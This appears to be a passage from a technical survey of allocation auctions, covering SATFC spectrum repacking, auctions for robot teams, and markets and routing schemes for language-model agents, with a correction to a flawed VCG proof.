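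SATFC uses several shortcuts based on the structure of the auction. Each check adds only one station, so SATFC can first try to move that station's neighbours and leave the rest where they are. It splits the map into regions that do not affect one another. It also stores earlier answers, because if a set of stations fits, so does every smaller set within it, and if a set does not fit, neither does any larger set containing it. An automatic search over 191 settings produced eight versions of the solver, which run in parallel.

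In simulated auctions, fewer than 3% of the checks in the crowded UHF band were hard, in the sense that the new station could not simply take a free channel. Newman and colleagues tested several solvers on 10,000 of these hard checks:

| Solver | Share solved within one minute |
|---|---|
| CPLEX or Gurobi (integer programming) | Under 50% |
| Best standard satisfiability solver | 80.0% |
| 20 standard satisfiability solvers in parallel | 81.6% |
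| SATFC | 96.0% |

SATFC solved 87.7% in under a second. Of the 9,603 checks it completed, only 121 showed that the station did not fit.

Around New York, where the VCG optimum was available for comparison, the clock auction with SATFC lost on average 4.8% more broadcaster value than VCG and paid 24% less. The 4.8% is relative to the value lost under VCG, so the extra loss is a smaller share of the total value of all stations.

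The few hard checks had a large effect on the outcome. In national simulations, a simple checker that only looked for a free channel solved 98.0% of checks, compared with 99.9% for SATFC. But auctions that used the simple checker cost 3.55 times as much, an extra $5.1 billion, and lost 2.85 times as much broadcaster value. A wrongly frozen price stays high for the rest of the auction, and a licence bought unnecessarily takes a station off air. Nobody could compute the optimum at national scale, so we don't know how far these results fall short of it. The simulations also used estimated station values and assumed that every owner bid honestly.

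### Teams of robots

Robots that have to visit a set of sites can divide the work by a sequential single-item auction. In each round, every robot finds the remaining site that would add the least distance to its route and bids that distance. The lowest bidder wins its site. With 10 robots and 30 sites, this takes at most 300 bids. A full combinatorial auction would require each robot to bid on more than a billion sets of sites.

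The sequential auction takes account of the distances between sites, which separate simultaneous auctions ignore. Suppose robot 1 is at kilometre 0 of a road, robot 2 is at kilometre 10, and the sites are at kilometres 4 and 7. In separate auctions, robot 1 wins the first site for 4 km and robot 2 wins the second for 3 km, a total of 7 km. In the sequential auction, robot 2 wins the site at kilometre 7 first. It can then reach the site at kilometre 4 by travelling 3 km more, while robot 1 would have to travel 4 km, so robot 2 wins both sites and the total is 6 km.

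Lagoudakis and colleagues proved in 2005 that this auction has an approximation ratio of at most 2 for total distance. A robot can always add a new site by travelling to it from a point on its route and returning to that point. The winning bid is therefore at most twice the shortest link between a point already on some route and an unassigned site. Over all rounds, these links add up to at most the length of the shortest network that connects every site to a robot. The optimal routes form such a network, so the auction's total is at most twice theirs. The proof assumes that distances are the same in both directions and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

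The guarantee is much weaker if the aim is to finish early. The longest route is no longer than all the routes combined, which is at most twice the minimum total. With n robots, that minimum is at most n times the longest route in the schedule that finishes earliest. The longest route is therefore at most 2n times as long as it would be in that schedule, or 20 times for ten robots.

An auction needs someone to collect the bids, which is difficult when robots can only communicate with those nearby. The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009, needs no auctioneer. Each robot builds its own list by repeatedly adding the task that raises its score most, then exchanges lists of the highest known bids with its neighbours. A robot that has been outbid on a task drops it and every task it added later, because the scores of those tasks may have depended on the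 lost one. The robots repeat both steps until their lists agree.

If adding tasks never makes another task more valuable and all robots have the same information, they reach the same allocation as a central greedy rule that always picks the highest remaining score. The rule's approximation ratio is 2. The number of exchanges is at most the number of tasks assigned times the number of links a message must cross to reach the most distant robot.

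Travel can break the first assumption. On the road above, visiting the site at kilometre 4 adds 6 km to robot 2's route, but only 3 km if the robot has already visited kilometre 7. The ratio of 2 for total distance still holds in such cases because it follows from the geometry of routes, but the bundle algorithm's guarantee does not. Neither method uses payments to make bids truthful, which is reasonable when one operator owns all the robots but not when competing firms own them.

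### Markets for language-model agents

Agents built on language models may belong to different firms, in which case private information matters again. VCG can help only if the exact optimum can be computed. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) studies advertisers that bid to influence a model's reply. It rejects VCG because finding the exact best reply, or the best model to write it, is too hard.

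*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) poses an allocation problem that is easy to solve exactly. Its system matches clients' requests to agents, each of which can handle a fixed number at once. Every request counts as one unit whatever its length, and the value of a match does not depend on the other matches. Minimum-cost flow therefore finds the best allocation in polynomial time, as it does for any capacity limit that only counts tasks.

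For each possible match, the system predicts the quality and speed of the answer and the cost of producing it. Language models can store intermediate results for text they have already processed, so the agent that handled the last turn of a conversation can often handle the next one at lower cost. The value of a match is a weighted combination of quality and speed, and its welfare is that value minus the cost.

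Each matched client pays for the agent's work and for the loss its match causes other clients. If two requests compete for one place, one worth 9 at a cost of 2 and the other worth 7 at a cost of 3, the first gets the place. Its client pays 2 for the work and 4 for the welfare the other request would have brought, so the client gains 3. A batch of 16 requests takes 17 runs of the flow algorithm.

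Liu and colleagues compared IEMAS with four learned methods and random assignment on three sets of questions. On CoQA, which consists of conversations, stored text covered 80% of what the agents had to read under IEMAS, compared with 53% under the next best method. The reported saving of about 35% in service cost is relative to a method called MFRouter. The saving was 27% relative to RouterDC, a cheaper method. On QuAC, a set of questions about long texts, IEMAS gave the fastest first response but cost 3% more than MFRouter.

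The incentive guarantee covers only clients and assumes that agents report their costs honestly. The implemented system uses a formula to compute each client's value for a request from the predictions, so no language model has to state that value.

The easy structure also disappears when services depend on one another. In the simulated markets of Lovén and colleagues, the greedy rule missed the optimum because dependencies partly overlapped. Their remedy is an intermediary that offers only allocations without these overlaps. The greedy rule then finds the best of those allocations, but the market admits fewer requests.

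### Auctions without payments

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, use an auction to improve answers rather than to reconcile competing interests. A planning model splits a question into steps, and each candidate model states how likely it is to complete each step correctly. Agora adjusts this confidence and gives the step to the model with the highest score,

p^γ − β × cost,

where p is the adjusted confidence, γ is at most 1 and reduces small differences near the top, and β says how much cost matters.

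The adjustment is necessary because the models are overconfident. For the model Grok 4.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 22 percentage points, and calibration on questions with known answers reduced it to 2. Without calibration, the auction did worse than the stronger single model on four of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction, stated confidence | Auction, calibrated confidence |
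|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (scientific figures) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

Some of these gains do not come from the auction. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised the single model's score to 70.0%. The final score was 71.9% with feedback about which answers were correct and 70.7% without it. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by more than three points. The clearest gain is on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the right figure and the other at reasoning about it.

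Agora pays nobody, so it has no truthfulness guarantee, but it doesn't need one because it has a single operator. If the models' owners earned money for each step their models won, they would have a reason to train the models to overstate their confidence. Calibration on past answers would not correct this if the owners changed the bias in response, because it only corrects a stable bias.

### Preferences that change with the prompt

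VCG assumes that each agent has a definite valuation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) objects that a language model's preferred outcome may change with the prompt, and claims to prove that VCG then gives some agent a reason to misreport.

The proof fails because it reverses the sign of the VCG payment. Suppose that under its actual prompt, an agent values X at 5 and Y at 3, and the other agents together value X at 10 and Y at 4. VCG chooses X. Under a different prompt, the agent would value X at 2 and Y at 9, and if it reported those values, VCG would choose Y.

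| Agent's report | Outcome | Payment under VCG | Gain under VCG | Payment in Guo's proof | Gain in Guo's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prompt | X | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Other prompt | Y | 6 | −3 | −6 | 9 |

Under VCG, the agent must pay the 6 that the others lose when the outcome changes from X to Y. In the proof, it receives 6 instead. With the payment's sign corrected, no such lie can benefit the agent, because X has the highest total value according to the agent's actual prompt. Once the prompt is fixed, the agent has an ordinary valuation and VCG is truthful.

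The remaining objection concerns whose values the mechanism serves. A firm that sends a model to bid has its own value for each outcome, but a badly worded prompt can make the model report different values. VCG then maximises the total of the reported values instead of the true ones. The firm still has an incentive to choose a prompt that conveys its true values, but it may not know which prompt does.

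Guo's estimates suggest that reversals are uncommon. For four models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, changing the prompt reversed the choice with a probability of 1.5% to 3.1%. The same models failed to play the best strategy in 11% to 19% of games that required looking no more than two steps ahead. Guo recommends mechanisms in which the honest choice is obvious at each step, as it is in the descending clock for owners of a single station.

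A mechanism's guarantee also does not ensure that a model will follow the honest strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two small models in a VCG auction for one item, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The highest value was 90 and the next was 65. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent with the highest value still won every time with both models, because any bid above 65 wins at the same price. If the second-highest value had been 85, a bid of 75 would have lost the item.

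In another test by Albayaydh and Zhao, three agents with private costs had to agree on how to divide five tasks without a central mechanism. They agreed in only 1 of 24 trials. There are 243 ways to assign five tasks to three agents, so a program that knew the costs could have found the lowest-cost assignment immediately. The agents, however, saw only their own costs and had to accept the same list within six rounds. The researchers kept no transcripts of these trials and could not establish whether the rules or the model caused the failures.
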